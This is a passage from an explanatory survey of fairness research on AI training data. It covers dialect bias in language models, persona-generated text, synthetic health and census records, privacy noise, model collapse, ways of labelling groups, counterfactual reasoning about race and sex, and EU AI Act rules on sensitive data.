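plus the equivalent term for x′. If her answers average 8 and the swapped answers average 9, the term is ½ × (8 − 9)² = 0.5. Scoring both sets under x prevents the reward model's reaction to the prompt itself from distorting the comparison.

Other language models, acting as judges, rated the resulting advice the most even-handed of any method tested. The researchers also used DiscrimEval, a set of hypothetical yes/no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. All their methods slowed the growth of bias during reward training, but none prevented it. The model started out even-handed partly because its developers had first fine-tuned it on text that never mentioned people, and it was not very helpful to anyone then.

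Of these experiments, DiscrimEval came closest to testing a realistic decision. A method that made the model give similar next-word probabilities for both prompts did well on the yes/no questions. But in longer answers, the same model added remarks about the person's race or gender, which a yes/no test cannot detect.

### Bias without group words

Swapping words can weaken the association between "nurse" and "she" because both words are in the text, but it gives a model no examples of how to treat people whose group shows only in how they write. Hofmann and colleagues measured bias based on dialect using tweets in African American English and standard American English, both in pairs with the same meaning and unmatched. They asked 12 versions of five language models about the person who wrote each tweet, without mentioning race.

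The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of the dialect, compared with 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of the dialect and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. No court decides on such evidence, so these figures do not predict real verdicts or sentences. The figures also combine results from matched and unmatched tweets, and the unmatched ones could differ in topic as well as dialect, though Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results overall.

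Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rating rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt indicated the group only through dialect, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice.

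The results show that a model can improve on prompts that name a group without improving on prompts that only imply it. They are not a test of counterfactual augmentation, because developers had trained these models in several ways, including filtering web text and rewarding preferred answers. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

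In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate tweets in African American English, and crowd workers' translations of them into standard English, on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They then fine-tuned the model to give both versions of each tweet the rating it had first given the standard one. People had written both versions, so only the ratings were synthetic.

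When the fine-tuned model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between dialects shrank for about half the traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it rated the two versions of a tweet side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and politeness. The side-by-side result matters for uses such as hiring, where an employer compares candidates. Even before fine-tuning, side-by-side rating made the bias worse, by an average of 52% for another model, DeepSeek-V3.

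Kondapally and colleagues also dispute that developers have dealt with overt bias. When DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated tweets side by side, the gap in ratings between dialects widened if the models were told which dialect each tweet was in. Hofmann and colleagues had named African Americans rather than the dialect, which may explain the different result. A model can learn to describe a racial group favourably and still give low ratings to writing labelled as non-standard.

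*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also exposed bias through comparison. GPT-4 seemed nearly unbiased on existing tests. On 98% of ambiguous questions, it correctly said that it lacked information, and its answers to 70 yes/no decisions differed little between groups. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels or names next to each word. In one typical response, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". Across the eight models, the associations followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

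Related decisions showed a weaker bias, also on 19 of 21 stereotypes. For example, after writing profiles of a Black and a White candidate, GPT-4 recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post, which more often went to the Black candidate. Because the model had to give each person a different job, even a slight preference could decide the outcome, so the task probably exaggerates how often a model would discriminate when judging people separately. The task also names the groups, so examples with the groups swapped might reduce this bias, but Bai and colleagues did not test this.

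The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are little evidence of how biased the strongest current systems are. But dialect bias affects more than one task and community. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found it in judgements about housing, for Nigerian varieties of English as well as African American English. A developer who built training pairs for one dialect would still have to check for bias against others.

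### Text in a group's voice

Developers who lack writing by members of a group can ask a language model to write as a member of that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared such text from four models with answers from 3,200 people across 16 identities. They asked members of each group questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today, and also asked outsiders to answer as if they belonged to the group.

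The models often sounded more like outsiders than like members of the group. For the question about living with an identity, the researchers made 24 comparisons per group, applying six measures of similarity to each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see pictures of the border. The effect largely disappeared when the task was to label or rephrase a given message.

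Generated answers were also less varied than human ones on nearly every measure. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. The models tended to describe non-binary people as all struggling to have their pronouns respected, while one participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. Adding such text to a training file would provide more material about a group but not more variety. The thousands of faces that Microsoft rendered from 30 scans of Black men have a similar limitation.

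Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same faults, because web text rarely identifies its author's group and because training rewards the most likely wording. The point about authorship is persuasive, but the point about wording is weaker, because the usual training penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of rare opinions. Later training on preferred answers may do more to narrow the range of opinions, as Wang and colleagues suggest for the GPT models.

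Two remedies partly worked. Giving the model a name common among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Making GPT-4's word choice more random made its answers more varied, but they became incoherent before they matched the range of meaning in human answers.

A model that writes training text can pass on its own biases, which *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls "bias inheritance". Some developers deliberately use generated biased text. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), a model lists identities, turns sample stereotypes into biased statements, and writes a three-step correction for each, which serves as training material. This method can produce many examples with little effort, but they start from stereotypes that people have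 already identified.

Dialect is especially hard to generate. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a test built from real African American English because synthetic versions miss some of its features. All six models tested preferred to continue the dialect in standard English, and adjusting the models' internal activations changed this preference more than fine-tuning did. Real examples are also scarce. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because the filters developers use to clean web text remove it disproportionately.

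## What generators lose or amplify

Many generators reproduce common patterns more faithfully than rare ones. Language models, for example, can continue a passage of African American English in standard English. Synthetic records meant to help a small group can therefore describe it less accurately than the real records did. Noise added to protect privacy can make this worse, as can training new generators on the output of old ones.

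### Uneven copies of health records

Researchers often use the synthetic records that hospitals release as a stand-in for real patients. Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, examined three published datasets made with HealthGAN, a GAN for medical records. To check whether each group had kept its share, they calculated

log disparity = log(odds of belonging to the group in the synthetic data / odds in the real data)

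The odds are the group's share divided by everyone else's. A result of zero means the share has not changed. The researchers call a group highly under-represented if the ratio inside the logarithm is below 0.8, and in the synthetic intensive-care records, Black patients and patients who died were both below that threshold.

Synthetic data can preserve a group's share of the records and still represent its members poorly. The synthetic version of an American sleep survey had nearly the right proportions of each age and sex, but changes in average sleep over time matched the real pattern well for people aged 15 to 24 and poorly for those aged 75 and over. In synthetic insurance claims for autistic children, diagnosis histories were generally accurate for White children and often inaccurate for Asian children.

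*Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues, 2022) measures the loss in intensive-care records. Over ten runs, the average share of Black patients fell from 9.89% in the real data to 6.53% in the synthetic data, while the share of White patients rose from 71.17% to 75.48%. The odds ratio for Black patients is about 0.64, well below the 0.8 limit.

They also trained random forests on the real and synthetic records to predict death within 30 days, and tested both on real patients. The models trained on real data favoured White patients. Those trained on synthetic data treated the groups more equally on average, but some favoured Black patients, so the synthetic data had not preserved the disparity that a researcher might want to study. In a second dataset, on heart disease, models treated the sexes almost equally when trained on real records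 but less equally when trained on synthetic ones.

Fairness corrections also worked differently on the two kinds of data. The researchers tried changing the threshold, reweighting the records, constraining the training and altering the finished predictions. In models trained on real data, all four significantly reduced the racial gap in error rates. In models trained on synthetic data, the reductions were smaller and not statistically significant, partly because those models started with a smaller gap, and accuracy still fell. Even so, a developer who chooses a correction by testing it on synthetic records can't assume it will work the same way on a model trained on real ones.

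### Why small groups suffer

A generator's training penalty, like a downstream model's, is a sum over records, so a generator that neglects 1% of them can still score well. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) describes two other reasons a generator may copy some groups worse than others. Estimation error arises because averages and correlations calculated from few records are less precise. Approximation error arises when a generator is too simple to capture a group's pattern. Suppose income depends only on age in group A, but on age and education together in group B. A generator that can link each column to only one other will copy A well and B badly, even with unlimited records of both.

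The two errors can compound. A generator that uses all the records to choose which columns to link tends to choose the links that matter to the majority. When Andrey and colleagues built artificial populations in which one group was both smaller and more complicated, several generators copied that group less accurately than a group that was only smaller or only more complicated.

They then tested the generators on nearly 490,000 US census survey records, which included about ten times as many White people as Black people. For each pair of columns, they measured the percentage of records that would have to change for the synthetic table to match the real one. AIM, a generator based on counts, averaged 3.2% for White men and 12.0% for Black men when run without privacy noise. Fitting a separate generator to each combination of race and sex reduced these averages to 1.6% and 3.0%. Most of the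 error for Black men therefore came from fitting one model to everybody, rather than from a shortage of records.

More faithful synthetic data did not always produce better predictions. With MST, a simpler generator, separate models reduced the copying error for Black men from 16.0% to 6.9%. But for the same group, the AUC lost by training an income predictor on synthetic instead of real data rose from 0.08 to 0.16. The separate models matched pairs of columns better on average but may have missed relationships that matter for predicting income. Developers therefore have to test synthetic data for each group on the task it is meant for.

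### Privacy noise

The limit that differential privacy places on each record's influence has an exact form. If D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, A is the method that produces the release, and S is any set of possible results, then

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. For a count, an agency can meet this condition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. The noise does not depend on the size of the count, because one person changes any count by one. With ε = 0.1, the average error is 10, which is 50% of a count of 20 but 0.5% of a count of 2,000.

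The noise can also change a group's size. Suppose a table divides a group of 20 people into ten cells of two, and a group of 2,000 into ten cells of 200. Noise will make some of the small cells negative, and the software replaces negative counts with zero. With the usual bell-like but sharply peaked noise (a Laplace distribution), a true count of c then averages

c + (1/2ε) × e^(−εc)

For a cell of two, this is about 6.1, so the group of 20 grows to about 61 while the group of 2,000 stays the same size. The small group's share triples from 1% to 3%, but about two thirds of its synthetic members come from noise.

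Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, found this pattern with PrivBayes, a generator that uses noisy counts this way. They call it a "Robin Hood" effect because it takes from the large group and gives to the small one. PATE-GAN had the opposite "Matthew" effect, after the biblical saying that whoever has will be given more. It divides the real records among several discriminators, so each gets few members of a small group. The discriminators then take a noisy vote on whether a generated record looks real. On hospital records where one sex made up less than a quarter of patients, PATE-GAN generated hardly any patients of that sex at most privacy levels. On images of handwritten digits, it produced no 8s when 8s were a tenth as common as the most frequent digit. This happened even without privacy noise, so the noise was not the only cause.

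Models trained on the synthetic data usually lost more accuracy, or lost it less predictably, for the small group than for the large one, whether the small group had grown or shrunk. The large group lost accuracy too, and Ganev and colleagues summarise the result as "everybody gets poorer". The researchers had balanced outcomes within each sex beforehand, so the real data had no link between sex and outcome, but PATE-GAN created one at very strict privacy levels. A model trained on such synthetic data could learn to discriminate even if the original records contained no such link.

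The results of Golob and colleagues' tests of causal cuts are compatible with this, although they seem to contradict it. When the cuts spared legitimate paths, the average parity gap was between 0.09 and 0.13 whether ε was 1, 10 or 1,000. Ganev and colleagues measured accuracy, and they found the largest effects at values of ε below 1, which Golob and colleagues did not test. Noise can make predictions for a small group much less accurate without changing how many of them are favourable, so a publisher who checks only the parity gap could miss the harm.

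Privacy also limits how much fitting separate generators helps. In the census experiment, with ε = 10, separate AIM models reduced the copying error for Black men from 8.2% to 4.4%. With stricter privacy (ε = 1), they reduced it only from 8.6% to 8.1%, and the AUC loss for Black men rose from 0.020 to 0.026. Each separate model is fitted only to its own group's records, so it can't use the majority's data to average out the noise. These AUC losses are small, however, and a good generator may be accurate enough for many purposes even under strict privacy.

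### Training on synthetic output

Errors can accumulate when the output of one generator becomes training data for the next. A developer may do this deliberately, or may collect web pages without knowing that a model wrote them. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the real data and its share shrinks by a fifth each round. After four rounds it is

5% × 0.8⁴ ≈ 2%

A group can also disappear by chance. If a generator with no bias draws 100 records and the group's share is 5%, the probability of drawing no members is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if one draw leaves only two members, the probability of drawing none in the next round is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Once the group is gone, later generators have nothing to learn it from. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for this progressive loss of rare cases and variety. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument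 that model collapse may affect marginalised communities and languages with little written material earlier and more severely, because they are often rare in the data.

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) tested repeated training on two image datasets of digits, coloured to create artificial groups, and two of faces, CelebA and FairFace. In one set-up, each classifier learned from labels the previous classifier had assigned. In another, each generator also learned from the previous generator's images. The chains ran for 40 rounds on digits and 5 to 10 on faces.

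On the coloured digits, chains containing only classifiers lost 10% to 15% of their accuracy, and the differences between groups grew. Chains that included generators deteriorated faster. On CelebA, where classifiers predicted whether a face was labelled attractive, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group, defined by gender, disappeared from the generated images. The generated faces for both CelebA and FairFace became useless for training classifiers within one to five rounds.

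The group that lost out was hard to predict. In one digit dataset, the images drifted towards a shape like an 8, which upset the balance of outcomes but hardly affected the balance of colours. In FairFace, the group proportions held while the images degraded. A developer could also miss the problem entirely, because a classifier appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair when compared with its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones.

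Wyllie and colleagues tried to counteract the loss with representative sampling, which they present as a simulation of algorithmic reparation, the idea of using models to redress past harm. For each training batch, the method

1. draws more generated images than the batch needs, usually 25% more;
2. uses classifiers to label each image with a group and an outcome;
3. fills an equal quota for each combination of the two, as far as the images allow;
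4. fills any remaining places at random.

For a batch of 100 with four combinations, the quota is 25 each and the pool contains 125 images. If one combination makes up 4% of the generated images, the pool will have about five images of it, so the batch will still be far from balanced. Over many rounds, though, the extra weight can slow that combination's decline.

With chains of classifiers, the method reduced unfairness on both digit datasets and on CelebA. It did not help on FairFace, because the first generator had already produced too few faces of people who were not White. The researchers also warn that repeatedly choosing the same group's images exposes them to more labelling mistakes and may speed up their decay. The most severe results came from training on synthetic images alone, so these experiments are better evidence of how collapse works than of how quickly it would happen in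 practice.

Language models can amplify stereotypes in the same way. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a model with half a billion parameters on biographies it had written by continuing the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of real ones. They then asked it to identify the professions of people in real biographies and compared its success rates for men and women. A score summarising the gap across 28 professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. The gap widened in favour of women for nurses and of men for professors, so the model was strengthening existing associations.

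Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear, partly because perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, kept improving. But they measured perplexity on each round's training text, which after the first round was largely the model's own writing. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 34% by the fourth round, when the gap also rose most sharply. In a variant where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the gap increased at first but finished at 13.5, close to where it began. By then the model was also worse at identifying professions and did no better than chance on the knowledge test. The experiment shows that repeated training can strengthen stereotypes, at least in a small model, but it doesn't show that fairness scores reliably give early warning of collapse.

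### Keeping real data in the loop

Defenders of synthetic data reply that few developers would discard all their real records. Real data does help a great deal. Suppose the generator still loses a fifth of the group's share each round, but a fraction f of every training file is fresh real data in which the group makes up 5%. If its share of the last generator's output was s, its next share is

s_next = 0.8 × [5% × f + s × (1 − f)]

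| Real data in each round | Group's share after four rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Real data stops the group from vanishing but does not correct the generator's own bias, so the share never returns to 5%. Keeping the original file and every later synthetic one instead leaves the group at 3.2% after four rounds in this example. The share keeps falling, but at a slowing rate. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which replacing old data and accumulating it produced sharply different results, and a later finding that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions.

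In experiments, the amount of real data in the training set affects model collapse. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the generated distribution drifted further from the real one each round when 10% of the training data was fresh, but remained stable when 90% was. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. In the experiments by Wyllie and colleagues, an even mixture of real and synthetic images greatly slowed the collapse.

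The most recent evidence suggests that a small group needs a larger share of real data than the dataset as a whole. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained generators for six rounds on files of 128 records that mixed fresh real data with the previous generator's output, some of it with noise deliberately added. They distinguished a rare category from its most typical members. In the clothing data, where the rare category was bags, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise pushed other items into the category while scattering the bags at its centre.

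In a simpler two-dimensional test, researchers forecast how often the core of a rare group would fall below half its proper share. With 40 real records in each file of 128 records, the risk stayed below 20% if the group made up more than about 3.5% of the real data. With 28 real records, the group had to make up more than about 6.5% for the risk to stay below the same limit. Full runs of the process were consistent with both forecasts. These thresholds do not apply directly to records of people, because the files were tiny and the added noise was artificial. But the bags example clearly shows why counting the synthetic records that carry a group's label is not enough to monitor that group.

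### Which faults engineering can fix

A group's shrinking share of the data is the easiest fault to repair, because a developer can condition the generator on group and request the right number of records. Differential privacy adds noise to the group sizes, but this matters little for large groups. Andrey and colleagues used only 1% of their privacy budget on group sizes. At ε = 1, that adds an average error of 100 people, which is negligible for the roughly 18,000 Black men in their training data but five times the size of a group of 20.

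Better models can also remove much of the approximation error, as the separate generators did for Black men in the census data. Estimation error is harder to reduce, because that takes more records or information borrowed from similar people. Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Health Data*, worry that synthetic data will discourage the collection of real data, because working with hard-to-reach communities is slow and expensive. They argue that diverse real data is still technically necessary for fairness.

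Better methods of adding privacy noise can preserve more accuracy at the same level of privacy, but any method that hides each person's contribution must distort data about a group of 20 more than data about a group of 2,000. The publisher has to choose between weaker privacy for everyone and less accurate records of small groups, whose members may also face the most harm if identified.

A developer who keeps the original data and knows which records are synthetic can largely prevent model collapse. But someone who trains on text from the web often doesn't know how much of it was written by models, or which ones. *SynthSentry* (2026), which presents a method for detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that the usual remedies assume control of the process, knowledge of the generator or access to labels.

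Even a perfect generator would copy a gap in hospital treatment or lending along with everything else in the data. Checking that it represents groups equally well also requires records of who belongs to which group. In the intensive-care data that HealthGAN copied, the race of 9.3% of patients was unknown, so nobody could tell how accurately the synthetic records represented those patients' racial groups.

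## How people are sorted into groups, and the law on recording it

A generator can balance only the groups recorded in its developer's data, and someone had to choose those groups and decide who belongs in each. US federal statistics, for example, long counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White, and the government adopted a separate category for them only in 2024. A developer whose data follows the older rule can balance White and Black patients and still not know whether the model works poorly for Arab Americans.

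A broad label can also hide which groups are missing from a dataset. United Nations University's *Algorithm Bias*, a 2023 article by Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that adding synthetic faces to a small African dataset works only if the dataset already includes every class of people in the African population. If the dataset has many Nigerians and no Ethiopians, adding 10,000 synthetic faces labelled "African" will correct the shortage of African faces but still leave Ethiopians out.

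### Four ways to assign a label

Hospitals and surveys usually ask people to choose their own group from a list. This respects how people see themselves, but someone with a Black parent and a White parent may have to pick one group, and some people decline to answer. The group a person chooses can also differ from the one others see. An employer who discriminates reacts to an applicant's name or appearance, so someone who identifies as Native American but whom employers take for White may not be treated as Native American.

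Developers who collect photographs from the web can't ask the people in them which groups they belong to, so they often pay annotators to guess. Annotators record appearance, which is closer than self-identification to what a prejudiced observer sees. But they apply their own country's categories and disagree most about people of mixed ancestry. A majority vote then turns the disagreement into a single label. Annotators also can't tell from a face that someone is non-binary.

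An automatic face classifier learns from such guesses and applies them to millions of pictures. Karpukhin and colleagues used one to label the real faces behind SynthFaces. Even a fairly accurate classifier can do badly on a small group. Suppose a file has 950 faces from group A and 50 from group B, and the classifier labels 90% of each group correctly. It labels 45 faces from B and 95 from A as B, so only 32% of the faces labeled B are from B. A generator that balances the file by these labels will mostly add faces that look like A. If the developer checks the result with the same classifier, the file will appear balanced.

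The Fitzpatrick scale groups people by skin type rather than race. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the 1970s to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which hardly ever does. The first version covered only white skin. Dermatologists later added types V and VI for brown and black skin, so these two types cover a very wide range. Buolamwini and Gebru used the scale in *Gender Shades* to divide faces into lighter and darker groups. It is useful for testing whether a camera or a skin-cancer model fails on dark skin, although lighting can change how dark someone looks in a photograph. It leaves out hair, facial features, language and ancestry, and members of one racial group can have several skin types.

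Which of these labels is best depends on the purpose. A developer of a skin-cancer model needs data on skin tone, while a developer looking for discrimination in hiring needs to know how employers perceive applicants.

### Combinations of attributes

People belong to several groups at once, and a model can treat every group equally on average while treating their combinations very differently. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in each of these four combinations:

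| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| White applicants | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The parity gap is zero by race and zero by sex, but Black women have a much lower approval rate than White women. If a generator learns only one adjustment for race and another for sex, both adjustments will be zero. The synthetic table will then show a 50% approval rate for all four combinations of race and sex, which hides the difference.

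Dividing records by combinations of traits quickly leaves few in each group. If a file records sex with 2 values, race with 5, age band with 4 and disability status with 3, there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 120 combinations. With 2,000 records, that is an average of about 17 per combination. An approval rate of 50% measured on 17 people has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Rare combinations have far fewer records than the average. If half the people are women, 5% belong to a given race, 10% to a given age band and 10% have a given disability status, and these traits are unrelated, the expected number of women with all three is 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that the file contains none.

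A developer can still use a conditional generator to produce 100 records for an empty cell, but those records will necessarily reflect an assumption about how the attributes combine.

Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson (2025), in *The ontological politics of synthetic data*, examined what happens to combinations when a generator copies a whole table. They used several GANs to make synthetic versions of 1990 US census data. The original data covered 40 countries of origin, but one of the first synthetic versions covered only 31. Small categories of education and occupation also disappeared. Lee and colleagues link these losses to mode collapse and to software that fits a bell curve to a column and cuts off its ends. Mode collapse seems the likelier cause for the missing countries, because countries are categories with no natural order.

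They could restore the missing countries by adjusting the generator, because they knew what to look for. Other errors appeared only when they compared several columns at once. The synthetic data reproduced the combination of age, income and gender fairly accurately, but it recorded 259 people as both female and a husband, compared with one in the original. Another 333 synthetic people were both single and a husband or wife. More than 100 of these were never-married husbands who earned less than $50,000 a year, a combination that did not occur in the original. The synthetic data also left out widowed women who worked in technical support, a group that was present in the original.

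Lee and colleagues call such errors "intersectional hallucinations". The name combines "hallucination", the AI term for invented output, with intersectionality, a theory from Black feminism about how systems of power such as racism and sexism interact in people's lives. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can remove these errors completely, because synthetic data must differ from the original to be useful. This goes too far for contradictions such as a never-married husband, because a developer can write a rule that rejects them and the remaining records will still be synthetic.

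But someone has to write each rule, and a table with 15 columns has 105 pairs of columns, 455 sets of three and 1,365 sets of four. Some rules also require a judgement about society. A female husband was legally impossible in the United States in 1990 but is unremarkable today. A rule against the combination would remove the 259 invented records and also the one in the original, which may have been a clerical error or may have been accurate. Lee and colleagues want publishers to describe the known errors in each synthetic dataset and to stop presenting any of them as suitable for every purpose. Their table might be suitable for research on age, income and gender, but not for a study of widows in technical support.

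### Switching a person's sex or race

Some synthetic records are meant to show how a person would appear in a different group. Developers who swap pronouns in a sentence, or cut arrows in a causal graph as in DECAF, assume that they can change a person's group separately from the person's other characteristics. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) dispute this assumption.

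Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but within departments women did about as well as men, and sometimes slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with few places for the number of applicants. In a standard causal model, sex (S) influences the choice of department (D), and both influence admission (A):

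D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

The model relies on modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one of these relationships without disturbing the other. The analyst can then imagine that everyone applies to the mathematics department, first with "male" on the form and then with "female". The difference in admissions is the direct effect of sex. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this approach, equates this effect with intentional discrimination.

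Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as a bodily trait that precedes and causes social facts. In their view, many of those supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. Similarly, owing rent to a landlord is part of what makes someone a tenant, not an effect of being one. Without the rent, the lease and the landlord, there is no tenancy left to study. If sex or race works like this, nobody can change it while holding everything else fixed, because some of the things held fixed are part of it.

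They conclude that a causal diagram cannot settle what counts as discrimination. On their account, to discriminate is to act wrongly on what it means to belong to a group, so people first need to work out what makes up the group and then argue about which treatment is wrong. People would have to argue, for example, about whether the crowding of women's departments is a neutral fact about Berkeley or part of how the university treated women. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related argument that there is no clear answer to what would have happened if a person had been of another race until someone specifies what race is and which imagined worlds are similar enough to ours to count.

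Defenders of causal models reply that they don't need to change every aspect of race. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposes changing one aspect, such as the race that someone perceives. For example, an experimenter can change the name on a job application without claiming to have changed anyone's race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reports the criticism that perception does not capture everything race involves. It also describes how the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow view race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of components that researchers can study separately.

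The most developed reply comes from Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, which accepts that race includes associated social traits and denies that an effect of race must hold those traits equal. Leavitt's example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. If y is the decision and v and v′ are the other contents of two files, such as the place of arrest, then an effect of race is

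y(Black, v) − y(White, v′)

An all-else-equal study gives both files the same contents. A within-race study lets the contents vary as they do in society, so that more of the Black arrestees come from Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, and more of the White ones from the wealthy Upper East Side of Manhattan. Suppose prosecutors charge at these rates:

| Place of arrest | Black arrestees | White arrestees |
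|---|---|---|
| Brownsville | 60% | 50% |
| Upper East Side | 50% | 40% |

If both groups come from the same mix of places, the effect of race is 10 percentage points. If 80% of the Black arrestees and 20% of the White ones come from Brownsville, prosecutors charge 58% of the first group and 42% of the second, and the effect is 16 points. Both figures are causal effects of what the prosecutor reads, but the second also includes the effect of the difference in where the two groups come from.

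The choice of measure can determine whether a study finds discrimination. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate by the within-race measure but showed no detectable preference by the all-else-equal measure.

Leavitt's argument requires that membership in a race stay fixed when the associated traits change. He bases membership on descent, actual or presumed, so a White person arrested in Brownsville is still White. This is convincing for a decision-maker who reads a file, and a downstream model is in the same position. Whatever race is, a developer can change the name or the race field in a loan application and see whether the score changes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection has more force against a synthetic record meant to show what a Black applicant's income and postcode would have been had he been White.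 *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) responds to this criticism by letting such attributes change along with the group when selecting people to compare with someone who complains of discrimination. The developer still has to decide how much each attribute should change, because no dataset contains that information.

### Difference on demand

Commercial generators offer the same kind of separation as a product feature. Jacobsen argues that critics who accuse algorithms of erasing social differences have missed that developers now tend to manufacture differences, because varied training data make models work better. He calls this logic "heterophily", in contrast to the homophily (attraction of like to like) that other scholars see in data analysis.

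Generating synthetic people with adjustable traits depends on what engineers call disentanglement, the ability to change one property of an image and leave the rest alone. Datagen, an Israeli company that closed in 2024, sold synthetic people with adjustable eyebrows, glasses, age and ethnicity. Its menu had seven ethnicities: African, East African, Hispanic, Mediterranean, North European, Southeast Asian and South Asian. It had no entry for East Asians, so a customer who requested equal numbers of each ethnicity would have received a balanced dataset in which nobody was labelled Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

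Once properties are separate, developers can recombine them. Microsoft researchers built a generator, ConfigNet, that could produce faces unlike any in its training data, such as children with facial hair. Other Microsoft research suggested that training on darker skin makes a model more robust, perhaps because the task is harder. Jacobsen objects that dark skin then becomes a means of improving the algorithm. Datagen advised customers to "reflect the task, not the world" and to spread known biases evenly through their data. It listed ethnicity, age and gender alongside lighting and smartphone camera type. Jacobsen argues that ethnicity, age and gender have a history of conflict and unequal power that camera types lack, and that treating them all as settings lets a company claim to have dealt with discrimination.

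His evidence comes from technical papers and company documents, so it shows how developers think about difference, not what happened to the people their models were used to judge. A developer who balances camera types and ethnicities with the same software can still care far more about errors in one than in the other. The Datagen menu is the stronger part of the case, because even perfect engineering would have given users control over only the seven ethnicities it offered.

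### What European law allows

The law may restrict developers who want better group labels. European data protection law generally forbids the use of special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, without a specific legal ground. Sex and age are not among these categories. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 added a ground for correcting bias. It let providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants, use the special categories when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

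The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date it entered into force, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Rule | Status |
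|---|---|
| Article 10(5) | Deleted |
| Article 4a, permission to use sensitive data against bias | In force |
| Duty to look for and correct bias in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| The same duty for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

Developers may therefore use sensitive data to look for bias before they are required to look for it. According to the regulation, this lets them prepare. The regulation also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. These groups may use sensitive data only if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension does not oblige them to look for bias.

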